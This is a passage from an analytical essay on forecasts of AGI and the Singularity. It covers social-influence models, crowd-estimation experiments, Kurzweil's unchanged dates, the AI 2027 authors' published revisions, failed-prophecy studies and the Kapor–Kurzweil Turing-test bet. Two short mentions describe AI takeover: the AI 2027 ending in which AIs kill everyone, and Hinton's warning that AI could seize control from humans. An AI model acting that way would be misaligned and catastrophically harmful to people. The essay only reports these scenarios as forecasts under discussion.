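The cascade model fits forecast dates less well than decisions about kidneys, because a patient can only accept or refuse a kidney, while a forecaster can name any year. Someone who hears "2045" but has evidence for a later date can say "2049", and others can learn about that evidence from the four-year difference. The 1992 paper notes that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the correct one. Cascades therefore explain yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take the Singularity seriously at all, better than they explain forecasts published as full probability distributions. They may also apply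 to people who only repeat a round, famous year.

### Averaging with someone who never moves

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model that suits dates better. Each person starts with an estimate, hears other people's, and moves to a weighted average of their own and the others'. Everyone then repeats this process. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) explains that the group ends up at a weighted average of its first estimates. A person's first estimate counts for more if many others listen to them or if they put a lot of weight on their own view.

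If a group keeps giving some weight to a forecaster who puts all the weight on their own view, the group's forecast eventually converges on theirs. Suppose a group starts at 2080 and in each round gives 20% weight to a famous forecaster who always says 2045. The 35-year gap shrinks by a fifth each round, so after *t* rounds the group's date is 2045 + 35 × 0.8ᵗ.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
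|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's date | 2080 | 2073 | 2067 | 2063 | 2059 | 2056 | 2049 |

After five rounds the group's date has moved 24 years, though the group has learned nothing new about AI. A journalist could easily report that experts were adopting the famous forecaster's view, and treat that as evidence that he was right. If the forecaster had given the group's date 20% weight in return, they would have met halfway, at about 2062.

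The people in this example mistakenly count the forecaster's opinion again in every round, as DeGroot's model has them do. A careful listener would take it into account once and revise his own forecast again only if he had new reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their 2021 review, call such models mechanistic because the people in them follow a fixed rule instead of working out what each statement is evidence for. Real people probably fall somewhere between the careful listener and the rule-follower, so experiments are useful.

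### The Zurich experiment

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. The students estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's individual answers for the remaining two.

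Seeing others' answers made the students' estimates much more alike and made the students more confident, but it did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The truth also ended up farther from the middle of the group's answers, by about one person on each side.

This can happen because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which the researchers call diversity. The table gives an example with three invented forecasters, assuming that the true date is 2060.

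| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 2030, 2050, 2070 | 2045, 2050, 2055 |
| Members' average squared error | 367 | 117 |
| Diversity | 267 | 17 |
| Squared error of the group's average | 100 | 100 |

The group's average forecast is 2050 both before and after the discussion, so it is no more or less accurate. But the earlier forecasts spanned the true date of 2060, and the later ones are all too early. A planner who prepared for the whole range of forecasts would have been ready for 2060 using the earlier set but not the later one.

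The table also shows how influence may have helped individual members. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. According to Becker, Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the groups' combined estimates. The researchers deliberately left out leaders and persuasion, so their results don't show how a dominant figure like Kurzweil would affect a group.

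### Groups with and without a centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested how one dominant person affects a group's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some joined networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of contacts. Others joined networks of the same size in which one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. People in both kinds of network answered alone first, then revised twice after seeing their contacts' average answer. A control group revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

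Becker's thesis gives these results for the two kinds of network, each tested 13 times:

| Change from first to last answer | Equal networks | Centralised, centre pulled towards the truth | Centralised, centre pulled away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's mean | 10% lower | 43% lower | 19% higher |
| Error of the group's median | 12% lower | 48% lower | 32% higher |

The diversity of answers fell by just over 40% in both kinds of network, much as in Zurich, yet the equal networks became more accurate. This is probably because people whose first answers were good changed them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. In the centralised networks, the group followed the person in the middle. The correlation between how far that person's first answer lay from the group's and how far the group then moved was 0.92. Averaged over all the trials, having a central person did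 not reliably make the group more or less accurate.

Later work has partly supported these findings. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw others' individual answers or only an average. Centola's review, *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022), concludes that groups improve most reliably when communication is less centralised. Centola co-wrote the 2017 study, so his review is not independent of it.

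Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, dispute that less centralised influence is generally better. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich experiment and the 2017 study. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few first estimates were far too high, and to hurt when the estimates were spread evenly around the middle. A few extremely high guesses can pull a plain average far off, but a leader picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

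Singularity forecasts have a long tail, since some people say "in 500 years" or "never". A median limits the effect of such extreme answers, and surveys of AI dates mostly report medians or average the probabilities instead of the years. These methods give most of the protection against extreme answers that letting one person lead might offer, without relying on any one person's judgment.

### Copying and shared evidence among AI forecasters

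The encouraging result for equal networks depends on accurate people being harder to sway. That is plausible when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, since most have some sense of how well they judge quantities. Nobody has had feedback on dating the Singularity, so forecasters who resist changing their dates may do so because of temperament or reputation. Tetlock found that famous experts were overconfident and less accurate, which suggests that the people who change their forecasts least on hard questions may even be the wrong ones to follow.

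Published dates may well influence AI researchers, since many of them don't seem to have a settled date in mind. People without one are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have recently seen. But researchers often misjudged how much they disagreed with their typical colleague, so they can hardly have been copying one another closely.

The surveys give a rough measure of Kurzweil's influence on researchers. Between 2016 and 2022 he kept his forecast of 2029 for human-level AI, while the researchers' combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2059. The gap shrank from 32 years to 30. In DeGroot's model, that means the researchers gave his date a weight of about 1% a year. The true weight could be larger if something else was pushing their date later, but the field clearly did not follow him. Their date moved much faster after ChatGPT's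 release, though his forecast had not changed.

That pattern fits the rival explanation, that forecasters agree more because they have all watched the same machines improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides another test. When its members rated AI's likely effect on society a second time, the superforecasters raised their average by more than the experts did, so the two groups moved closer together. If they had only been moving toward each other's views, the experts' average, which was already higher, would have fallen. Something outside the panel must have raised both averages, whether new AI systems or other people's bold claims.

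In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project both moved their dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and stayed two years apart. Averaging their dates with each other's would have narrowed that gap, while a shared response to new results, or to a change in methods they both use, would have left it about the same.

Shared evidence is a better reason to agree than copying, but it doesn't make forecasts independent. If thousands of researchers change their dates after ChatGPT's release, they are all responding to one event. If they misjudge what it implies, their forecasts will all be wrong for the same reason, perhaps that fluent conversation is a poor guide to other abilities. The correlation in the formula would be high even if none of them had read anyone else's forecast.

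Copying can also lead readers to count one opinion twice. Suppose Dora thinks 2040, and Emil's own reasoning points to 2060. Emil respects Dora, so he publishes the midpoint, 2050. Farah's reasoning also points to 2060, and she averages it with the two published dates to get 2050. Dora's view now makes up half of Farah's answer, although she is one of three people. The average of their separate views would have been about 2053. Emil could have prevented this by also publishing the date from his own reasoning, so that Farah could use that instead.

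## What happens when one person's forecast needs correcting

When many people take a date from one forecaster, they repeat his mistakes and depend on him to correct them. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 for two decades. *AI 2027* has moved its dates several times, later and then earlier, and published the reasons.

### Charismatic authority

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's authority. They may follow tradition, as subjects do when they obey a hereditary king, or rules, as citizens do when they obey an elected official. Or they may follow someone who seems to have exceptional gifts, as disciples follow a prophet. Weber called this last kind charismatic authority.

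If people accept a forecast because they believe the forecaster has a gift for prediction, someone who says that 2045 looks too early seems to be saying that he has lost that gift, and admirers defend him instead of the date. Correcting a mistake also damages his reputation more, because people expect a seer not to make the kind of mistake that anyone can make in a calculation.

Weber also thought that charismatic leaders must keep proving themselves, and that followers leave when the successes stop. A forecast set forty years ahead postpones the decisive proof, and smaller successes can serve as proof until then. That may be why Kurzweil's admirers repeat his 86% score so often.

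Journalists have called Kurzweil "ridiculously accurate", as if accuracy were a personal talent rather than the result of a method others could use. Some of the belief in a 2045 Singularity must rest on him personally, because his published calculation gives that year only with the threshold and growth rate he chose. If he changed the date to 2055, many outlets would probably report it without asking which number in the calculation had changed.

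Unlike a revelation, Kurzweil's forecast can be checked. He published his data, and critics have reworked his argument step by step. He gives nobody orders, and readers lose nothing by saying he is wrong. But many of the people who repeat his date have never checked his argument.

### How corrections fail

A forecaster can avoid admitting a miss by deciding that the prediction meant something else, as Kurzweil did when he argued that "commonly" does not mean everywhere. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, is a starker example. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) quotes her telling a UFO magazine afterwards that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Her follower Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been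 lifted, which nobody could disprove.

Forecasters can also move a date without saying why. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He now expects medicine to start outpacing ageing in the early 2030s, so over twenty-five years his date has moved about twenty years later. He doesn't seem to have explained publicly which assumption failed. The reason matters for his 2045 forecast too, because merging with machines would require devices inside the body. If biology or clinical trials delayed the gains in life expectancy, they could also delay the merger.

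Personal hopes can make a later date painful to accept. Kurzweil's father, Fredric, a pianist and conductor, died in 1970, when Ray was 22. Kurzweil has kept his father's letters, scores and other papers, and hopes AI will one day use them to recreate him. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, so each year of delay makes him less likely to live to see this.

This doesn't show that Kurzweil chose the date because of his wishes, and the Maes-Garreau law, which ties forecasts to the forecaster's lifespan, did badly in tests. Kurzweil has also already had a modest version of his wish without a Singularity. He and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, worked on a chatbot that answers questions with passages from his father's writings.

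Followers may have more to lose than the forecaster. Michigan State University had dismissed Laughead, a doctor in its health service, for promoting Martin's prophecy too aggressively. On the night the saucers failed to come, he said he had given up just about everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Someone who has built a career or a circle of friends around a predicted date for the Singularity could feel the same.

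Forecasters can resist such pressure, however. In February 2024 Kokotajlo was planning his finances around a 50% chance of AGI within about three years, but a year later he moved his median date later. Businesses built on the Singularity are also less exposed than Laughead was. Singularity University could keep selling its courses if Kurzweil changed his date from 2045 to 2060.

### The AI 2027 authors' revisions

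Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI could automate coding and then AI research during 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. In one ending, AIs kill everyone by mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast since 2018. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians from 2018 and early 2020 are rough, because Lifland inferred them from probabilities that Kokotajlo had given for 2040.

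| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No figure | None |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No figure | None |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI lean towards early dates |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than Lifland had expected |
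| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | New models of the steps between good benchmark scores and automated coding |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a corrected and then a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Because the forecasters publish their assumptions, readers can see why a date changed. The April 2026 change relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace human programmers from three years of work to one, which takes about 1.6 fewer doublings (log₂ 3) to reach.

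Suppose, for illustration, that eight doublings had remained. The wait would fall from 8 × 5.5 = 44 months to 6.4 × 4 = 26 months, 18 months sooner. Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding by about that much, though his real model is more complicated. Someone who thinks one year of work is too low a requirement can add the 1.6 doublings back.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end after about 51, in mid-2029. People who grade their own forecasts tend to be generous, but Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering of their averages; counting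 every prediction equally would have given 75% from the start.

The forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again in August 2026. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November all six authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors.

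### How the press treated the revisions

Newspapers paid most attention to the January 2026 revision, which moved the forecast dates later. The *Guardian* said in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner*'s reprint, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reports that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

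The AI Futures Project objected that such stories compared two different statistics. The authors had thought 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), while the new dates were closer to medians. The median can be much later than the mode when a forecaster gives some chance to very late dates. The journalists had also mistaken output based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, but a reader of the news could easily think they had moved by seven.

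The authors were partly responsible for this, because they had put 2027 in the title and, they admit, had not reported their old medians very prominently. The Independent did quote Kokotajlo's explanation that his timelines had been longer than 2027 when he published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

If revising its forecast hurt the group's standing with the press, the harm didn't last. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the group's next essay, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. But by then he had moved his dates earlier again and interest in AI risk was growing, so nobody knows how the group would have fared if it had kept moving its dates later.

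Zvi, a blogger who covers AI, complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who changed their dates after METR's report should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. He agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Kokotajlo's record gives this complaint some support. A forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict whether the next piece of news will raise or lower their probability for an event. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier four times, later four times and then earlier three times, so he changed direction only twice out of ten chances. If a coin toss decided the direction of each move, two or fewer changes would happen about 5% of the time. Long runs like these are typical of someone who takes in new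 evidence gradually.

However, the comparison with a coin toss is rough, partly because median dates move later when an event doesn't happen. Someone who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year has a median forecast 6.6 years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later even though nothing surprising has happened.

### Hinton's change of mind

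Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, abruptly changed his forecast in 2023. In May, just after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That week he wrote that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

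Hinton's main reason was the way machines learn. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by copying numbers, while people have to teach one another slowly through language. He had also noticed that large language models seemed to know far more than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, and concluded that their learning method might be better than the brain's. These are reasons to think that machines can overtake people, but they don't help much in choosing between a forecast of 5 years and one of 20.

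Hinton's reversal brought him more attention, and people are still listening. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports his warning that AI could one day take control from humans. Admitting that he had misjudged his own field and that his life's work might be dangerous made him more believable. But he had moved towards the more dramatic forecast. A famous scientist who announced that AI was further away than he had thought would probably get less coverage, so Hinton's reception doesn't show that the public welcomes corrections in general.

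Geoffrey Hinton has also had to correct a forecast whose date was too early. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in 2025 he conceded that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, though not the direction. The concession did little visible harm to his reputation, perhaps because that reputation rests on his research.

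### What an unchanged date can mean

Kurzweil may have kept his dates out of conviction, because his model is good, or because he ignores new evidence. We can't tell which from a single year, since it doesn't include how sure he is. He could have gone from a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2029 to a 70% chance without changing anything he says in public. In 2024 he said it would probably come sooner than 2029, so his opinion seems to have changed even though his published date is the same.

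His decision to keep the 2029 date looks reasonable. Hardware improved more slowly than he projected, which favoured a later date, but AI software improved faster than most specialists expected, which favoured an earlier one. The two could roughly cancel out. Other forecasters have since moved their dates closer to his, so someone who had copied their 2016 dates would have had to revise them more than someone who had copied his.

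Keeping 2045 is harder to defend. Kurzweil now seems to expect much less growth in intelligence by then, yet he hasn't changed the date, which suggests that it no longer depends on his calculation. He could answer this objection by republishing the calculation with today's prices and saying how large an error would make him change the date.

### What happens when the date passes

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), about Dorothy Martin's group, which expected a flood. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers, all pretending to be believers. They reported that the members had avoided publicity before the flood was due. When no flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world, and the members began calling newspapers.

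Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by finding an excuse for its failure and persuading others that it was right. On this account, a missed date could make a movement stronger.

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to challenge almost every part of the story. The group had sought recruits for months. Laughead had sent letters to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine had printed two of them. Martin believed that aliens had ordered her to spread the news. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. They counted the hour-plus Martin spent explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December as part of a quiet period, but presented her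 hour-and-a-half lecture to an airman on 18 December as proselytising.

The observers also influenced what they were recording. Martin thought Riecken had a special spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken pressed the members to admit failure, then told Laughead that he was losing faith himself. Laughead replied with his speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the spared world. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

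According to Kelly, the believers soon gave up the prophecy. The group dissolved, and Martin's later followers filled 24 books with her teachings without defending the flood prophecy or the message that explained why the flood hadn't come. He cites later studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed dates mostly weakened conviction or recruitment.

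The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruitment was narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954. Kelly answers that belief in UFOs is irrelevant, since the psychologists' claim was about this particular prophecy. Both can be right, because the members dropped the date but kept the outlook that had made it believable.

Kelly's case also does not refute cognitive dissonance in general. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a psychologist's defence of the theory, points to thousands of experiments and says that Festinger never claimed that belief always intensifies or stays intense. One commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, adds that Festinger himself fits the theory. If Kelly is right, Festinger saw his prediction fail, explained the failure away and persuaded the world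 that he had been right. But he also had a career to protect, which would explain his conduct without any dissonance.

Scholars also dispute how often groups survive a failed date. Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, concluded that many do. Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find than vanished ones, which makes survival look more common than it is. He also rechecked Melton's five examples of survival and found that two of the groups had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and the fate of another can't be verified, which leaves one sound example.

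These studies are only a rough guide to Kurzweil's case. Festinger and his colleagues expected belief to intensify only if people believed deeply, had acted in ways they couldn't easily undo, held a belief specific enough for events to refute, recognised that events had refuted it, and had other believers around them. Most readers of an article about 2045 have done nothing irreversible, and the Singularity is vague enough that they might never agree it had failed to happen.

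If 2029 passes without human-level AI, the most likely result is therefore a quiet version of what happened after 1954. People would stop mentioning the year and keep expecting exponential progress. There would be no cult to collapse, but readers might not correct their beliefs either, and could accept the next date just as easily.

### The Singularity as a religious idea

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Kurzweil and Moravec repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Those writings describe a corrupt present, a new world that will soon replace it, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. In the AI versions, biology confines people, history moves inevitably towards intelligent machines, and minds escape into better bodies or virtual worlds. Geraci also thinks such promises help AI researchers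 win prestige and money.

The likeness to religion is real, and Kurzweil's hope of defeating death and recovering his father strengthens it, but an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it resembled Genesis. Astronomers accepted it once it fitted the observations. Kurzweil makes a similar defence, writing that his view is a matter of understanding, not faith.

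The origin of a belief matters when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. If people would hope for a Singularity around 2045 regardless of progress in computing, the number of believers is not evidence about the date. Geraci's argument is therefore a good reason to give less weight to enthusiasm, but it has no bearing on the price of computing or the capacity of a brain. It is also easy to find similarities to the apocalypse in any forecast of vast change, including one that later comes true.

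### The bet with Kapor

A bet can force a correction that admirers and critics would otherwise keep arguing about. In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil made the first long-term bet through the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) states that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor says this is true and Kurzweil says it is false. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

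*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three human judges each interview a computer and three people by text, without knowing which is which. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a session includes at least three trials.

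Repeated trials make luck less important. If a program fools each judge with probability *p*, and the judges decide independently, it fools at least two of three with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A program that fools a judge 30% of the time would meet the first requirement in about 22% of trials, and one that fools a judge 70% of the time would meet it in about 78%.

These rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests that machines are said to have passed. In 2014 organisers in London claimed that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a teenage boy, had passed one. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript, although accepting the claim would have helped his side. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests, but a determined judge can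 try many more trick questions in two hours.

The bet was still open in autumn 2026, and the Long Now Foundation doesn't appear to have declared a winner. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Traders on Manifold, a small prediction market, gave him 60% at another time. Some of the difference may reflect doubt that anyone will organise such a demanding test before the deadline.

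The institution running the bet is a weak point. Gwern says in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the foundation's betting site never caught on, was practically unusable for several years and should close. But the site has settled a prominent dispute. In 2008 the investor Warren Buffett bet about $1 million that an index of large American companies would outperform hedge funds over ten years. His opponent, Ted Seides, conceded early, in May 2017. Seides blamed the index for doing unexpectedly well, but he couldn't claim to have won.

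Kurzweil's bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 only partly tests his forecast of human-level AI by that date, since a computer could pass by text and still be unable to repair a car. If no computer passes in time, he will publicly lose the bet and can't claim a partial success, even if one passes in 2033.

The bet can't test the 2045 forecast, because a program could talk like a person without merging with anyone or multiplying human intelligence. A second bet could, but Kurzweil would first have to say what share of people must have joined their brains to computers, how much better they must then perform on an agreed test, and who would judge. He could also name results he expects by 2035, so that readers could check them while he is still in his eighties.

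## Whether to follow one forecaster or many

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet may stay open until the end of 2029, so readers who want a date for the Singularity before then have to decide whom to trust. They can follow one person with a detailed theory, such as Kurzweil, or the combined forecasts of a large group. Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy, but groups of experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

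### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can sensibly choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions about it. Knowing slightly more than an ignorant public isn't enough. By that standard there may be no experts on the date of the Singularity, because nobody has shown that they can answer such questions. Goldman also describes a weaker kind of expert, who knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Kurzweil and many of his critics are experts in that sense.

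Laypeople can judge only part of an expert's argument. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind 2045, but few can judge whether 10¹⁶ calculations per second would match a human brain. For claims they can't judge, Goldman suggests watching how the experts answer each other, since someone who can rebut every objection probably knows more than an opponent who can't. Quick, polished replies are weaker evidence, because a debater can rehearse them. Kurzweil answered Allen fairly well, since Allen had ignored most of his book, but Kurzweil doesn't explain in the book why a Singularity needs a billion times human brainpower.

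Other people's agreement with a forecast supports it only if they would have been less likely to agree had it been wrong. Suppose a columnist would repeat Kurzweil's date 80% of the time whether or not it was right. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the date is right by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so it leaves them unchanged. An engineer who redoes the calculation might agree 80% of the time if the date is right and 40% if it is wrong, so her agreement doubles the odds. Her agreement counts even if she starts from Kurzweil's own argument, as long as she would probably have caught a mistake in it.

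Credentials are hard to use here because they certify different skills. Kurzweil's inventions show that he is a good engineer, and AI researchers' publications show that they understand the systems, but neither shows skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have shown that skill, but mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to distant dates.

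Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. A reader can discount what Kurzweil writes in his own books, or what a chief executive says about his own product, but a bias shared by a whole field is harder to discount. If researchers competing for grants all judge their results generously, for example, a survey of their field would reproduce that bias. Public forecasting sites have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that people who forecast AI on Metaculus are unusually interested in the subject.

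Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. The Singularity will be harder to check because people define it differently, and the answer will come too late to help people choose a forecaster. Laypeople therefore have to rely on a forecaster's record with other predictions.

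Some philosophers doubt that this kind of evidence helps laypeople much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing experts' reliability does not dependably lead to a better justified judgement. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts have much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true.

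### Disagreement between equals

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Philosophers call two people peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it, but philosophers dispute what peers should do when they reach different conclusions.

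Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), defends the equal weight view, on which each peer should think the other just as likely to be right. If one gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other gives it 70%, both should move to roughly 50%. Elga argues that anyone who favours their own side can come to think they are the better judge without any evidence for it. Suppose a forecaster has disagreed with a peer about 100 predictions and assumes each time that she has a 60% chance of being right. She would conclude, without checking any results, that she had won about 60 of the disagreements and her peer about 40.

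The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who criticized *When Prophecy Fails*) objects that this ignores what the evidence supports. If it supports 30%, the person who said 30% shouldn't have to move as far as someone who misread it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is itself evidence, and that many independent opinions can outweigh one's own reading. But he thinks people should add those opinions to the original evidence, not replace it with them. His advice is hard to follow, since someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as confident as someone who hasn't.

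Elga's view also applies less often than it seems. He points out that in messy disputes the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as a peer. The dispute over the Singularity's date is of this kind, since someone who expects it by 2035 probably also disagrees with a sceptic about how much AI speeds up research and how quickly past technologies spread.

Giving similar weight to well-informed forecasters is a sensible default for a reader who hasn't studied the question. But a reader who has worked through Kurzweil's calculation also knows that 2045 depends on a threshold Kurzweil chose, which remains true however many people repeat the date. Kelly seems right about this.

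### What one success shows

People often decide to follow a forecaster after one striking success. Suppose 1,000 people publish predictions about AI, and 5% of them are skilled. Skilled forecasters are right 60% of the time and the others 20%. On a given prediction, 30 of the 50 skilled forecasters will be right, and so will 190 of the 950 others. A person who was right therefore has only a 30 in 220 chance of being skilled:

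P(skilled | hit) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

Each further independent hit multiplies the odds of skill by three (0.6/0.2), and each miss halves them (0.4/0.8).

| Hits in a row | Skilled forecasters with this record | Others with this record | Chance of skill | Chance that the next prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 30 | 190 | 14% | 25% |
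| 2 | 18 | 38 | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 59% | 43% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 81% | 52% |
| 5 | 4 | fewer than 1 | 93% | 57% |

After one hit, the chance that the forecaster's next prediction is right rises by only three percentage points. After three hits in a row, about eight unskilled people still have perfect records, and a journalist looking for a gifted forecaster could easily pick one of them. Someone with three hits and two misses has a 26% chance of being skilled, so an admirer who mentions only the hits makes skill look more than twice as likely.

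These numbers depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the hits are independent, and many of Kurzweil's are not. The second is that the prediction is about as hard as the example assumes. If unskilled forecasters would be right only 5% of the time, a single hit raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 39%. Goldman similarly argues that a lucky guess is very unlikely when a question has countless possible answers, such as which sequence of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon.

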